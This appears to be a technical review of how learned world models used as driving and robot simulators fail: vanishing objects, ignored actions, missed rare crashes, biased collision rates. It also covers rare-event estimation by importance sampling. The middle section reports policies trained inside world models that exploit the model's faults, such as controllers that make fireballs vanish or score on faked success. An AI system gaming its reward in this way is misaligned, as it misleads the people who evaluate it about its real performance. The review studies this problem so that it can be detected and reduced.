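# Physical Implausibility and Rare-Event Blind Spots in Driving and Robot World Models

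## How driving and robot world models are used for testing, and how they fail

In driving and robotics, a world model is a learned model that predicts what a vehicle or robot will observe next, given its past observations and its actions. Most current world models produce video. Given a few camera frames and a planned movement, they generate the frames that the cameras would plausibly record if the machine made that movement. Developers use world models to train self-driving cars and robots, to plan, and to test policies. A policy is the software that turns observations into driving or robot actions. Testers can use a world model to run a policy through many situations without a road or a robot. The results are useful to the extent that they agree with results from a reference environment, which is either the real world or a conventional simulator that testers already trust.

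Road tests are expensive and rarely include dangerous events, which *ZYT-World* (2026) gives as a reason for developing a driving simulator of this kind. Some events should not be staged with a real robot at all, because they can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) mentions a robot that might put a piece of plastic on a stove or leave broken glass on the floor. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) gives more unusual cases for its own world model, including a tornado and an encounter with an elephant.

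### One closed-loop test, step by step

The carmaker XPeng describes a typical procedure in *X-World 1.6* (2026). The tester picks a recorded drive and starts a little before the event of interest, so the policy has time to respond. The recording supplies the first camera images and the position and speed of the ego vehicle, the one the policy drives. Before the test cycle begins, the tester also sets the lanes, traffic signals and other road users (vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians).

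1. The policy receives the current images from all seven cameras and outputs an action or a short planned path.
2. The simulator moves the ego vehicle accordingly.
3. The world model generates the images that the cameras would record from the new position, using the earlier images and the scene settings.
4. The new images go to the policy, and the cycle repeats.

A rollout is a run in which the model's predictions feed back into it at each step. In *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for driving world models, a run ends when the ego vehicle completes its route, collides with something or leaves the road. XPeng's engineers mainly want to know whether a failure they have already recorded happens again.

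Robot tests follow the same cycle. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) sets out a protocol for a robot that opens and closes drawers. Each policy starts from a given observation and then receives only generated frames, for at most 113 steps. Its score is the share of runs that succeed. In Google DeepMind's version, people watch each eight-second rollout and mark it as a success or a failure. Because they are judging generated video, a trial counts as a success if the object lies in the box in the last frame, even if a real object would not have ended up there.

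These tests are closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions change what it observes next. Open-loop evaluation, as *Drive&Gen* (2025) describes it, measures how closely a planner's predictions match the recorded answer, with no interaction between the planner and its surroundings. Suppose a policy steers 20 centimetres too far left at every step. In an open-loop test, the next image still comes from the human driver's car in the middle of the lane, so the error never accumulates. In a closed-loop test, the policy soon drifts into the wrong lane and has to respond to what it sees there.

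*HelloWorld* (2026) points out a difficulty specific to the closed loop. As the run goes on, the policy acts on generated images, while the world model builds on its own earlier output and on movements that nobody recorded. Both move away from their training data. Coverage is how much of the range of situations and actions those data contain, and many of the faults below are worst where coverage is thin.

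### What a world model consists of

Most video world models have three parts. An encoder compresses the camera frames into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent representation. A dynamics model predicts the next latent representation from the earlier ones and the action. A decoder turns the prediction back into pictures. The compression reduces the computation needed for learning and prediction, and Zeng and Dong (2026) add in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that it helps a long prediction stay coherent.

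World models predict the future with two main techniques, both described in the review *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2025). An autoregressive model generates the future piece by piece, each piece based on the ones before it. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a coherent picture remains. Simulators for closed-loop testing often combine the two, using diffusion to generate each short piece and producing the pieces in order. According to *ZYT-World*, high-quality diffusion needs tens of denoising steps and lets early frames depend on later ones. Closed-loop testing needs faster generation, and it can't use later frames because they depend on actions the policy has not yet taken. Developers therefore train a faster model to imitate the slow one, but this tends to magnify errors over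 a rollout.

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, write the whole model as a probability distribution, *o* ~ *f*(· | *h*, *a*), where *h* is the history of observations, *a* the coming actions and *o* the future observations. In training, the developers mix a recorded future *x* with Gaussian noise ε:

*x*(τ) = α(τ)·*x* + σ(τ)·ε

As τ grows, α falls and σ rises, until only noise is left. The network learns to undo this mixing one step at a time, so it can generate a video by starting from pure noise. With the history and actions fixed, the initial noise alone determines the video, and a new draw of noise gives a different future. If a robot drops an open bag from high above a table, the contents may spill in one rollout and stay in the bag in the next.

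The inputs that steer generation are called conditioning. Google DeepMind's robot simulator takes a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. *X-World 1.6* accepts the ego vehicle's motion, the positions of other road users, lane geometry, traffic-light states, road markings and a text description of weather and light. How much the tester specifies affects what the test can reveal. If the tester scripts an oncoming car's path, the world model only has to draw the car; otherwise, it also has to predict how the driver would behave.

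A conventional simulator, of the kind that grew out of game engines, keeps a list of objects with their shapes, positions and speeds, moves them by written rules of mechanics, and then renders a picture. A truck stays in the scene as long as it is on the list. The drawbacks, according to Google DeepMind's team, are that somebody has to build or collect every object, that soft materials and people are hard to simulate, and that making the pictures resemble real camera images can take months. Replaying recorded logs avoids these problems because the cameras recorded real events, but a recording cannot respond to the policy being tested. If the policy brakes where the human driver did not, the rest of the replayed scene continues unchanged.

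A world model responds to actions and looks like camera footage without using the list, but it also lacks the guarantee that the list provides. In its base training, *X-World 1.6* learns by comparing its output with recorded video, and no term in that comparison refers to mass, force or contact. Whether a place looks the same on a second visit depends on the model's memory. *ZYT-World* keeps a limited window of past frames, and its developers note that once a place has left the window, the model would redraw it from general patterns on the next visit. They add a separate memory to prevent this. XPeng's engineers supply some of their models with a 3D reconstruction of the fixed surroundings. These additions make the two kinds of simulator less distinct than they were.

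### The kinds of failure

The usual word for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen is hallucination. Baraldi and colleagues prefer "pathologies". They generated driving scenes with five models and robot scenes with a sixth, looked for anomalies, and sorted them under five headings, each with a pictured example:

- **Visual quality:** a truck has an odd, unreal shape.
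- **Temporal consistency:** a blue car abruptly appears from the back of a truck.
- **Traffic adherence:** a truck crosses a road while the signals change in an inconsistent order.
- **Physical conformity:** a car's heading changes abruptly between two frames, and traffic lights float in the air.
- **Condition consistency:** the prompt asks for a red object to come out of a pot and go on a burner, and only the lid ends up there.

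The review also counts models that output control commands as world models, but gives them a separate list. Those models are policies, and a test should find their crashes. The five headings above are a good first way to sort faults in generated video, but they are broad, and later work has split them into faults that an annotator can recognise.

Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) state a rule for object persistence in *RoboProbe*: an object should never duplicate itself, appear from nowhere or vanish. A video breaks this rule if a second gripper appears beside the robot's own, or if a van crossing the ego vehicle's path fades out just before the impact, an example from *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026). Annotators have to distinguish these failures from cases where an object leaves view for a legitimate reason. *RoboGaze* (2026), which defines 30 types of failure in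 robot video, counts a disappearance as a failure only where occlusion cannot explain it, and treats an object that enters from outside the frame as normal.

World models can also let solid objects pass through each other. *RoboGaze* shows a robot hand going through a cup for less than a second in an otherwise convincing clip. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) illustrates the driving equivalent, in which two vehicles overlap. This fault matters a great deal in a crash test, because no collision occurs when two cars slide through each other.

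Impossible changes of speed are harder to notice because each frame can look perfect by itself. At ten frames a second, a car that appears three metres ahead of where it should be has travelled 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) too fast between frames. A larger jump counts as teleportation. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) gives a clear example from the video game Pong, in which the ball jumps back into play just after scoring.

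World models also make errors when they generate contact between objects. A rigid object, such as a mug, may squash or morph in the gripper, or it may start to move before the robot touches it. Yang and colleagues treat these as separate violations. Whether deformation is a fault depends on the material and the situation. A sponge should compress when gripped, and a car door should buckle in a crash but not while the car is parked.

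World models can also ignore actions. For example, the policy may command a hard left while the generated road continues straight ahead. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* describes the mechanism as a collapse onto a future that no longer depends on the action, so the model behaves like an ordinary video generator. This reduces action fidelity, which is how closely the generated future follows the action the model received. A viewer who does not know the command cannot notice the fault, because the video itself may be flawless.

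Drift is the growth of error as a rollout gets longer. Each generated frame is slightly wrong, and the next frame builds on it, so the errors add up. In a driving video, a distant car may slowly shift out of place over the later frames. Limited memory causes related faults. *MemoBench* (2026) tests how models handle things that change out of view, and its failure types include objects that lose their identity and objects that return to an earlier state.

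The last failure, the missing rare event, differs from the others because no single video contains a mistake. The event may be scarce in the training data. Fleet recordings mostly show dry weather, daylight and steady cruising, a pattern *ZYT-World* reports in its own logs, and the dangerous moments they recorded almost always ended safely, a skew known as survivorship bias. The event may also be missing because, although the model gives it a sensible probability, it doesn't occur in any of the rollouts the tester samples. If each rollout has a 1 in 100 chance of a spill, the chance of seeing none in 50 independent rollouts is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. The five headings in the October 2025 review would not catch this failure, because they are all used to grade one video at a time.

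### Faults of appearance and faults that change the outcome

Physical plausibility is how well generated motion and contact follow the laws of physics, not how real the picture looks. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, distinguish perceptual hallucinations, such as blurred textures or inconsistent lighting, from dynamical ones, such as a glass that shatters before impact. They consider the perceptual kind merely aesthetic.

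In testing, a fault in appearance can matter more than a violation of physics. A blurred shopfront is harmless, but a blur over a distant pedestrian may keep the policy from braking. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* uses "perceptual" for a different fault, in which the encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar thing with the nearest familiar one before the dynamics model has predicted anything. This could have serious consequences if, for example, an overturned trailer came out as a patch of road. A floating traffic light violates gravity but may not affect the policy's behaviour, provided that its colour is right.

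It is more useful to judge a fault by whether it changes the test result, meaning that the same policy, from the same start, would have received a different verdict in the reference environment. A reviewer cannot determine this from the video alone. *RoboGaze* grades severity from 1 (a cosmetic flaw) to 5 (an impossible event that invalidates the whole execution), but it explicitly excludes harm to a policy from its scheme.

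Some of the available evidence bears on that criterion more directly than the rest. Theory can show when small prediction errors must distort a score, but not how large the errors of actual models are. Laboratory experiments use simple moving bodies whose laws are known exactly, which helps to isolate causes, but these setups are very different from traffic. In benchmarks, people or a VLM judge (a vision-language model that scores video) mark violations in generated clips, usually with no policy in the loop.

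Crash tests start the model shortly before a real collision and report collision recall, the share of real collisions that the model also predicts. A model that always predicted a crash would have perfect recall, so recall means little without the false collision rate, the share of collision-free cases in which the model predicts a collision. Studies of how often crashes occur use importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they happen and then weights the results to estimate the true rate.

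Closed-loop audits look for faults while a policy or a series of commands drives the simulation. Paired trials run the same policy in the world model and in the reference environment and compare the outcomes directly, but they are expensive, and nobody wants to stage the cases that matter most for safety. Trials of remedies add crashes to the training data, or add structure such as an occupancy grid (a 3D map of which small volumes of space are filled), and measure whether the faults become rarer. Disclosures from companies and regulators cover systems in actual use, but the companies largely choose what to publish.

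## Why errors in a world model can make a policy look safer than it is

In a test run, a world model can miss a collision that would really have happened, which lowers the policy's measured collision rate, or generate one that would not have happened, which raises it. Which effect is larger depends partly on how often the policy really crashes.

### From the true collision rate to the measured one

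Let *p* be a policy's true collision rate, the share of test scenarios in which it would crash in the reference environment. Let *r* be the model's collision recall and *f* its false collision rate. Real collisions make up a share *p* of the scenarios, and the model reproduces a fraction *r* of them. The other scenarios, a share 1 − *p*, are free of collisions, and the model adds one to a fraction *f* of them. The measured rate *q* is the sum:

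*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect diagnostic tests, where *r* is the test's sensitivity and *f* is one minus its specificity (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*).

If *r* and *f* are the same for two policies, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (*r* − *f*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂)

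so the true gap shrinks by the factor *r* − *f*. Take an invented example in which one policy crashes in 2 percent of scenarios and another in 1 percent, and the false collision rate is 2 percent.

| Collision recall | Measured rate, riskier policy (true 2%) | Measured rate, safer policy (true 1%) | Measured gap (true gap 1 point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.16% | 2.08% | 0.08 points |
| 0.90 | 3.76% | 2.88% | 0.88 points |

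With a recall of 0.10, the two policies look almost identical in the model, even though one crashes twice as often as the other. In 10,000 runs of the riskier policy, the model would show 216 collisions, of which 196 would be false. The gap between the policies reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at about 1,100 scenarios per policy in the reference environment, about 3,200 in the model with a recall of 0.90, and about 250,000 in the model with a recall of 0.10. Better recall restores most of the gap, but the collision rates are still wrong because false collisions add almost two percentage points to each.

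If *r* equals *f*, the measured rate is the same whatever the policy does. If *r* is smaller than *f*, the riskier policy looks safer. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *World Models Dream of Success*, which tested a released robot model that assigns each planned action sequence a value for its prospects of success. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and replayed altered action sequences in the simulator to establish which ones failed. On one group of tasks, the model gave a low value to 21 percent of the failures and 30.5 percent of the successes. On another, its recall was high, with a low value for 97 percent of the failures, but it also gave a low value to 99.7 percent of the successes.

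### The crossover

Subtracting *p* from both sides of the formula shows when the measured rate is too low:

*q* − *p* = *f* − *p*(1 − *r* + *f*)

The measured and true collision rates are equal at *p* = *f*/(1 − *r* + *f*), which is about 2.2 percent for a recall of 0.10 and a false collision rate of 0.02. A policy with a true rate above this threshold looks safer than it is because missed collisions outnumber false ones, while a policy below it looks more dangerous. Both invented policies are below it, so they look more dangerous than they are even though the model misses nine crashes in ten. The riskier one is close to that threshold, so its measured rate of 2.16 percent is only slightly above its true rate of 2 percent. The safer one has a measured rate more than double its true rate of 1 percent. A policy with a true rate of 10 percent would have a measured rate of 2.8 percent.

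The same model can therefore err in opposite directions on two test sets. In ordinary traffic, where a competent policy seldom crashes, most measured collisions may be false. In scenarios chosen for their danger, *p* is high, and with the same recall the model misses most of the crashes. If the model never generates a false collision, the crossover falls to zero and every policy with any crashes looks safer than it is. Low recall is a realistic assumption for driving, since *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* found that existing models rarely generate a recorded crash.

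A tester who knows *r* and *f* can solve the formula for the true rate, *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*), which is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The correction is very sensitive to error when *r* − *f* is small. In the example, it multiplies the standard error by 12.5, and a tester who puts the false collision rate at 1.9 percent instead of 2.0 would estimate the riskier policy's true rate at 3.2 percent. Edwards and colleagues show the same problem with a much more accurate test, a rapid HIV test with a sensitivity of 94.1 percent and a specificity of 96.9 percent. The correction changed an observed prevalence of 5.3 percent to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. They also warn that error rates measured in the validation data have to hold in the study. For a driving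 policy, this means measuring them on the kinds of crashes and near misses that policy has.

### When the errors differ between policies

So far we have assumed that *r* and *f* are the same for every policy, but there is little reason to expect them to be. Policies crash in different ways, and a model may reproduce a rear-end collision at a traffic light far more reliably than a sideswipe during a merge. A policy that drives unlike the humans in the training data also puts the model in situations with few training examples, where false collisions and missing vehicles may both be more common.

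Small differences in error rates between the two policies are enough to reverse their ranking in this example. If recall is 0.05 for the riskier policy's crashes and 0.10 for the safer one's, the measured collision rates become 2.06 and 2.08 percent, so the riskier policy looks safer. The ranking also reverses if recall is 0.10 for both but the safer policy's false collision rate rises from 2.0 to 2.1 percent. The measured rates are then 2.16 percent for the riskier policy and 2.18 percent for the safer one.

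Medical statisticians have studied this problem in vaccine trials, where a test may detect infections better in one group than in the other. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated a test that detected 97.5 percent of infections among the vaccinated and 92.5 percent among the unvaccinated, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was. Swapping the two figures made it look more effective than it was. Robot world models can also err more for some policies than for others. One model that *PrimeSim* (2026) used for comparison understated the success of the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points, far more than its average error.

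### Why a low average error does not protect rare events

Developers often measure a world model by its average prediction error. Suppose the error in each scenario lies between 0 and 1, and the average is *ē*. If crashes make up a share *p* of scenarios, the average error on crashes can be as high as *ē*/*p*. When *ē* and *p* are both 1 percent, that limit is 1, the maximum possible error. A model that always predicts a safe ending reaches this limit, since it is right in 99 percent of scenarios but misses every crash, giving it a recall of zero.

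Video makes the imbalance worse. In a ten-minute recording at ten frames a second, a one-second impact occupies 10 of 6,000 frames, and the pedestrian may fill only a small part of each. If the model leaves the pedestrian out, the average error over the recording barely changes.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found a wider version of this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*: a model's accuracy in predicting one step ahead did not always correlate with the performance of a controller that used it. A model can be accurate on average over its training set and still be too inaccurate in the few situations that determine whether a task succeeds. One-step accuracy also leaves out the errors that accumulate over a long rollout.

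### Choosing the best of many policies

Developers usually test dozens of versions of a policy and advance the one with the best score. Suppose 100 policies all have a true collision rate of 2 percent, and a developer runs each through 1,000 scenarios in a perfect simulator. The average is 20 collisions, but the counts vary by chance, and the lowest is typically about 10. The winner's reported collision rate would then be about 1 percent, half its true rate. Decision researchers call this the winner's curse, or the optimizer's curse.

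New scenarios remove that kind of luck but do not correct a fault in the world model. Suppose the model reproduces half of the crashes for some of these policies and only 5 percent for the others. With a false collision rate of 2 percent, the measured collision rate is 2.96 percent for the first group and 2.06 percent for the second. The developer will pick from the second group no matter how many scenarios the test includes, because the model rarely reproduces the ways those policies crash.

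In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise employment above the level of random assignment. When they used a predictive model to choose assignments and a model to evaluate them, the reported gains were still about 60 percent. They also prove that this upward bias can persist when the model is accurate on held-out data and when a separately trained model evaluates the choice. One cause is that learning methods pull predictions towards a default where data are scarce, so both models can be wrong in the same places. Two driving models trained on the same recordings of safe driving could easily share a blind spot for this reason. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) instead evaluates the chosen policy on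 real outcomes that were not used to choose it.

### Training a policy inside the model

Selection picks from existing policies, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, step by step, to raise its reward. When the reward comes from a world model, the policy gets as much reward from a fault that makes failure look like success as it does from real skill.

The historical case is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), in which an agent had to dodge fireballs in a scenario from the video game Doom. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained a model to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They then optimised a small controller entirely inside that model and moved it to the real game. A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's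 predictions were.

| Temperature | Average survival in the model | Average survival in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

In the game, the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did slightly worse than a random policy, which survived 210 steps. Two faults lay behind results like these. In some early experiments, the agent found movements that made fireballs disappear as they formed, which is exploitation in the strict sense. At a temperature of 0.10, however, the model had lost the dangerous event altogether. The monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so any policy would have scored highly without training. Raising the temperature added randomness, which brought the fireballs back and made the agent's movements less reliable at removing them. At 1.15, the controller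 did better in the game than in the model. At higher temperatures, the model became too hard to learn from.

The same problem occurs in current robot work with far larger models. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A video model generated the results of each movement, and a classifier judged from the generated frames whether the task had succeeded. In one example, the generated video shows a successful grasp, but the real robot fails to pick up the object when it makes the same movements.

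In the training curves, success inside the world model kept rising while success in LIBERO, the reference environment, lagged behind. The team then ran the improved policy in LIBERO and retrained the world model on the results, and the two curves moved closer together. A comparison with equal amounts of data supports their explanation. On two groups of tasks, a world model trained on 2,500 runs of the original policy led to an average success rate of 77.5 percent. Replacing 1,000 of those runs with runs of the improved policy led to 82.5 percent. Starting some generated runs close to where the policy tends to fail, so that less error could build up beforehand, also helped. Without this step, the average was 79.7 percent. Across all four groups, the complete method raised success from 40.5 to 69.5 percent for policies that began with one demonstration per task.

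Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, cite that result and try to make faulty video less rewarding. They trained a second network to give each eight-frame clip a hallucination score *H*, using differences between generated and recorded clips as the training signal. The policy then receives the reward

*R̂* = (1 − *αH*)*R*

where *R* is the original reward and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. On 50 clips that people had labelled, the network gave a faulty clip a higher score than a sound one 94 percent of the time. A detector that looked only for poor image quality managed 31 percent, worse than a coin toss, which means that the faulty clips tended to be the better-looking ones.

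The gains in policy performance were smaller and less even. Average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks rose from 48.7 percent before reinforcement learning to 63.7 percent after it. The paper's version of WoVR, which did not retrain the world model, reached 60.9 percent. On one of the three groups, the penalty lowered success from 64.0 to 61.6 percent, although a stronger penalty raised it to 66.2 percent. On a physical G1 robot, success over two tasks rose from 67.5 to 80 percent, but this is a difference of five successes in 40 trials, which chance could easily produce.

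Both robot studies mainly report how good the final policy was. A more direct measure is the exploitability gap, the difference between what an optimised plan achieves in the model and what it achieves in the reference environment. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) found that recent papers on generative world models almost never report it. The gap can be small. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns stayed close on a task that involved swinging a two-link pendulum upright, probably because the controller looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. But *AD-R1* (2025) reports that driving models trained on data without crashes generate safe futures for unsafe plans and so give those plans high rewards.

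### Whether a correct ranking is enough

A developer may care less about the exact collision rate than about which policy is better. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) argues that a model that underestimates every policy by the same amount still ranks them correctly, however large the error. The formula for *q* also preserves the ranking, as long as *r* and *f* are equal across policies and *r* is larger than *f*. Some robot models rank small sets of policies perfectly, including the eight tested in *PrimeSim* and the five in *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026).

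The *PrimeSim* policies, however, had success rates from 29 to 85 percent. Differences that large can still be visible despite errors that would hide a one-point difference in collision rate. A ranking that is good overall may also be wrong for particular dangers, since *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that agreement on success rates did not consistently extend to types of failure.

Training poses a harder problem, because it searches a continuous range of policies instead of comparing a few finished ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if a set includes all the small variations of some policy, the model reverses the real order of at least one pair of policies in it. The only exceptions are when the model orders the whole set exactly as reality does, or when either the model or reality gives every policy the same score. The idea behind the proof is that if a small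 change to a policy raises its score in the model and lowers it in reality, the model ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this.

The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and the reversal may be too small to matter. The same paper therefore also bounds its size. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, let *H* be the effective number of steps that count, and let *δ* be the model's largest error in next-state probabilities over all states and actions. Model and reality cannot disagree about a pair by more than *ε* each if

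*H* < √(*ε*/*δ*)

Over 100 steps with a maximum total of 100 points, *δ* must be below 1 in 10,000 to rule out disagreements larger than 1 point. This limit must hold in every state, including those just before an impact, where a low average error does not guarantee it.

Even a perfect ranking of policies does not show whether the best one is safe enough to release, because that depends on its actual collision rate. A ranking can still save work. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* proposes using rollouts to decide which policies to compare first, but ruling a policy out only on evidence from real outcomes.

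## Estimating the rate of rare crashes with generative scenario models

A good policy crashes so rarely that even a perfect simulator would need an enormous number of runs to measure its collision rate. Testers try to reduce that number with a generative scenario model, which learns what the policy is likely to encounter, such as where other vehicles start, how their drivers behave or how large the sensor errors are. A conventional simulator usually runs the scenario, although a video world model can both generate and run it. Testers steer the scenario model towards dangerous scenarios and, if they want to estimate a crash rate, correct the result for the bias this introduces.

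### How many runs plain random testing needs

Plain random testing, also known as Monte Carlo, draws *n* scenarios at their natural frequencies and divides the number of crashes by *n*. With a true collision rate *p*, the expected number of crashes is *np*, and for a rare event the count typically varies by about √(*np*) from one test to the next. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, start from the resulting relative error:

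√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)) ≈ 1/√(*np*)

Estimating the crash rate with a relative error of 10 percent therefore requires observing about 100 crashes, however rare crashes are. If the policy crashes once in a million runs, the tester needs about 100 million runs.

It takes fewer runs to show that the rate is below some limit, if the policy never crashes. The chance of *n* crash-free runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about *n* = 3/*p*. About 3 million crash-free runs therefore rule out a rate above one in a million with 95 percent confidence. A single crash raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs.

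Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for road miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating such a rate to within 20 percent would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same cars. A safer fleet would need even more miles because its deaths would be rarer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher.

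How much simulation helps depends on how fast it runs. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 707.2 million simulations of two cars meeting at a crossroads and found 1,028 collisions, enough to estimate the collision rate with a relative error of about 3 percent. Commercial driving software is much slower to test. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, needed 26 hours for 2,000 runs of an autonomous truck's software, or about 47 seconds per run. At that speed, 100 million runs in sequence would take about 150 years.

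### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses weights to correct for drawing dangerous scenarios too often. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* under the scenario model, and let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the policy crashes in it and 0 otherwise. The collision rate is the sum of *m*(*x*)*c*(*x*) over all scenarios. Suppose the tester draws scenarios from a different distribution, *g*. Multiplying and dividing by *g*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

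*p* = Σ *m*(*x*)*c*(*x*) = Σ *g*(*x*) · [*m*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)] · *c*(*x*)

The expression on the right is an average over scenarios drawn from *g* that weights each crash by the likelihood ratio, *w*(*x*) = *m*(*x*)/*g*(*x*). To estimate it, the tester adds up the weights of the crashes and divides by the number of runs. On average, this estimate is the same as in plain testing, as long as *g* can produce every crash that *m* can.

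Take an invented example. The car ahead brakes hard in 1 run out of 1,000, and the policy crashes in 1 percent of those runs and in no others, so its true collision rate is 1 in 100,000. Plain testing with 10,000 runs would expect a tenth of a crash. Now the tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half of the runs. Each of these runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Among 10,000 runs, 5,000 contain hard braking and about 50 end in a crash, so the estimate is

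50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001

which is the true rate. The relative error is about 14 percent, and plain testing would need 5 million runs to match it.

The estimate becomes unreliable when *g* rarely produces one type of crash. Suppose the policy also hits pedestrians who step out at night. This happens in another 1 in 100,000 natural runs, so the true crash rate is now 2 in 100,000, but under *g* it happens in only 1 in 10 million. In 999 tests out of 1,000, no such crash appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining test, it appears once with a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to about 1 in 100, which is 500 times too high. The estimate is still correct on average over many tests, but in practice no one runs the test a thousand times. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger for language models, where the estimate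 can collapse if the sampling distribution under-covers an event, even though rare events have become more frequent in the sample.

Testers could in principle also apply importance sampling to a video world model by drawing unusual values of the initial noise more often. The distribution of that noise is known, so they could calculate the importance weights directly.

### Searching for dangerous scenarios

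The ideal *g* would draw only crashes, in proportion to their natural probability. Every weight would then equal *p*, and one run would give the exact answer. Testers approximate this *g*, because building it exactly requires knowing *p*.

The cross-entropy method does this in rounds. The tester draws a batch of scenarios, runs the policy in each and ranks the runs by a safety measure such as the shortest time to collision. The tester then refits the sampling distribution to the most dangerous runs, usually between 1 and 20 percent of the batch, with weights that correct for how they were drawn. The next batch, drawn from the refitted distribution, is usually more dangerous. O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to a highway scenario in which models trained on recorded traffic drove the surrounding cars. It sped up the estimate by a factor of 2 to 20, which would reduce the 100 million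 runs in the earlier calculation to between 5 and 50 million.

Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to make occasional hostile moves in otherwise natural traffic. *How corner is a corner case?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places this approach among methods that concentrate tests on critical cases while keeping the estimate unbiased.

Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely way for a policy to fail. A learning agent controls the disturbances, such as the error in a truck's perception of a nearby car's position. At every step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so implausible errors are penalized more. If a run ends without a collision, the agent receives a fixed penalty plus one that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. Reinforcement learning then moves the agent towards collisions that need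 only modest errors.

Diffusion-based failure sampling looks for variety. It uses a diffusion model that turns random noise into a sequence of sensor errors instead of a picture:

1. The diffusion model generates a batch of error sequences.
2. The simulator runs the policy with each one and records how close the vehicles came.
3. The tester keeps the closest encounters and retrains the diffusion model on them.
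4. The cycle repeats until many of the generated sequences end in collisions.

Engineers can learn a great deal from these collisions and may also use them as training data, but the collisions alone don't give a failure rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes falsification, the search for individual failures, from failure-probability estimation. To estimate a failure probability from the collisions, the tester needs to weight each one, which requires knowing the probability with which the search method generated it.

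### Tests at a crossroads and on a commercial truck

Wang's crossroads study is unusually informative because its authors first found the collisions by brute force. In each run, the ego vehicle enters from the south and controls only its acceleration, while its sensor misjudges the position and speed of one other car. The researchers made the sensor noisy enough to produce a workable number of failures, so the collision rates describe this test and not a real car. Over three weeks on a computer cluster, they collected more than 1,000 collisions for each direction from which the other car could come. They then compared a diffusion sampler with the cross-entropy method on three measures:

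- **Failure rate** is the share of generated runs that end in a collision.
- **Density** is how well the generated collisions match the common types in the brute-force sample, and it can exceed 1.
- **Coverage** here means how much of the variety in that sample the generated collisions capture, from 0 to 1.

| Other car comes from | Natural collision rate | Failure rate, diffusion / cross-entropy | Density, diffusion / cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion / cross-entropy |
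|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 688,000 | 21.3% / 0% | 0.90 / none | 0.80 / none |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% / 0.7% | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.24 |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% / 1.4% | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.38 |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% / 1.3% | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.48 |

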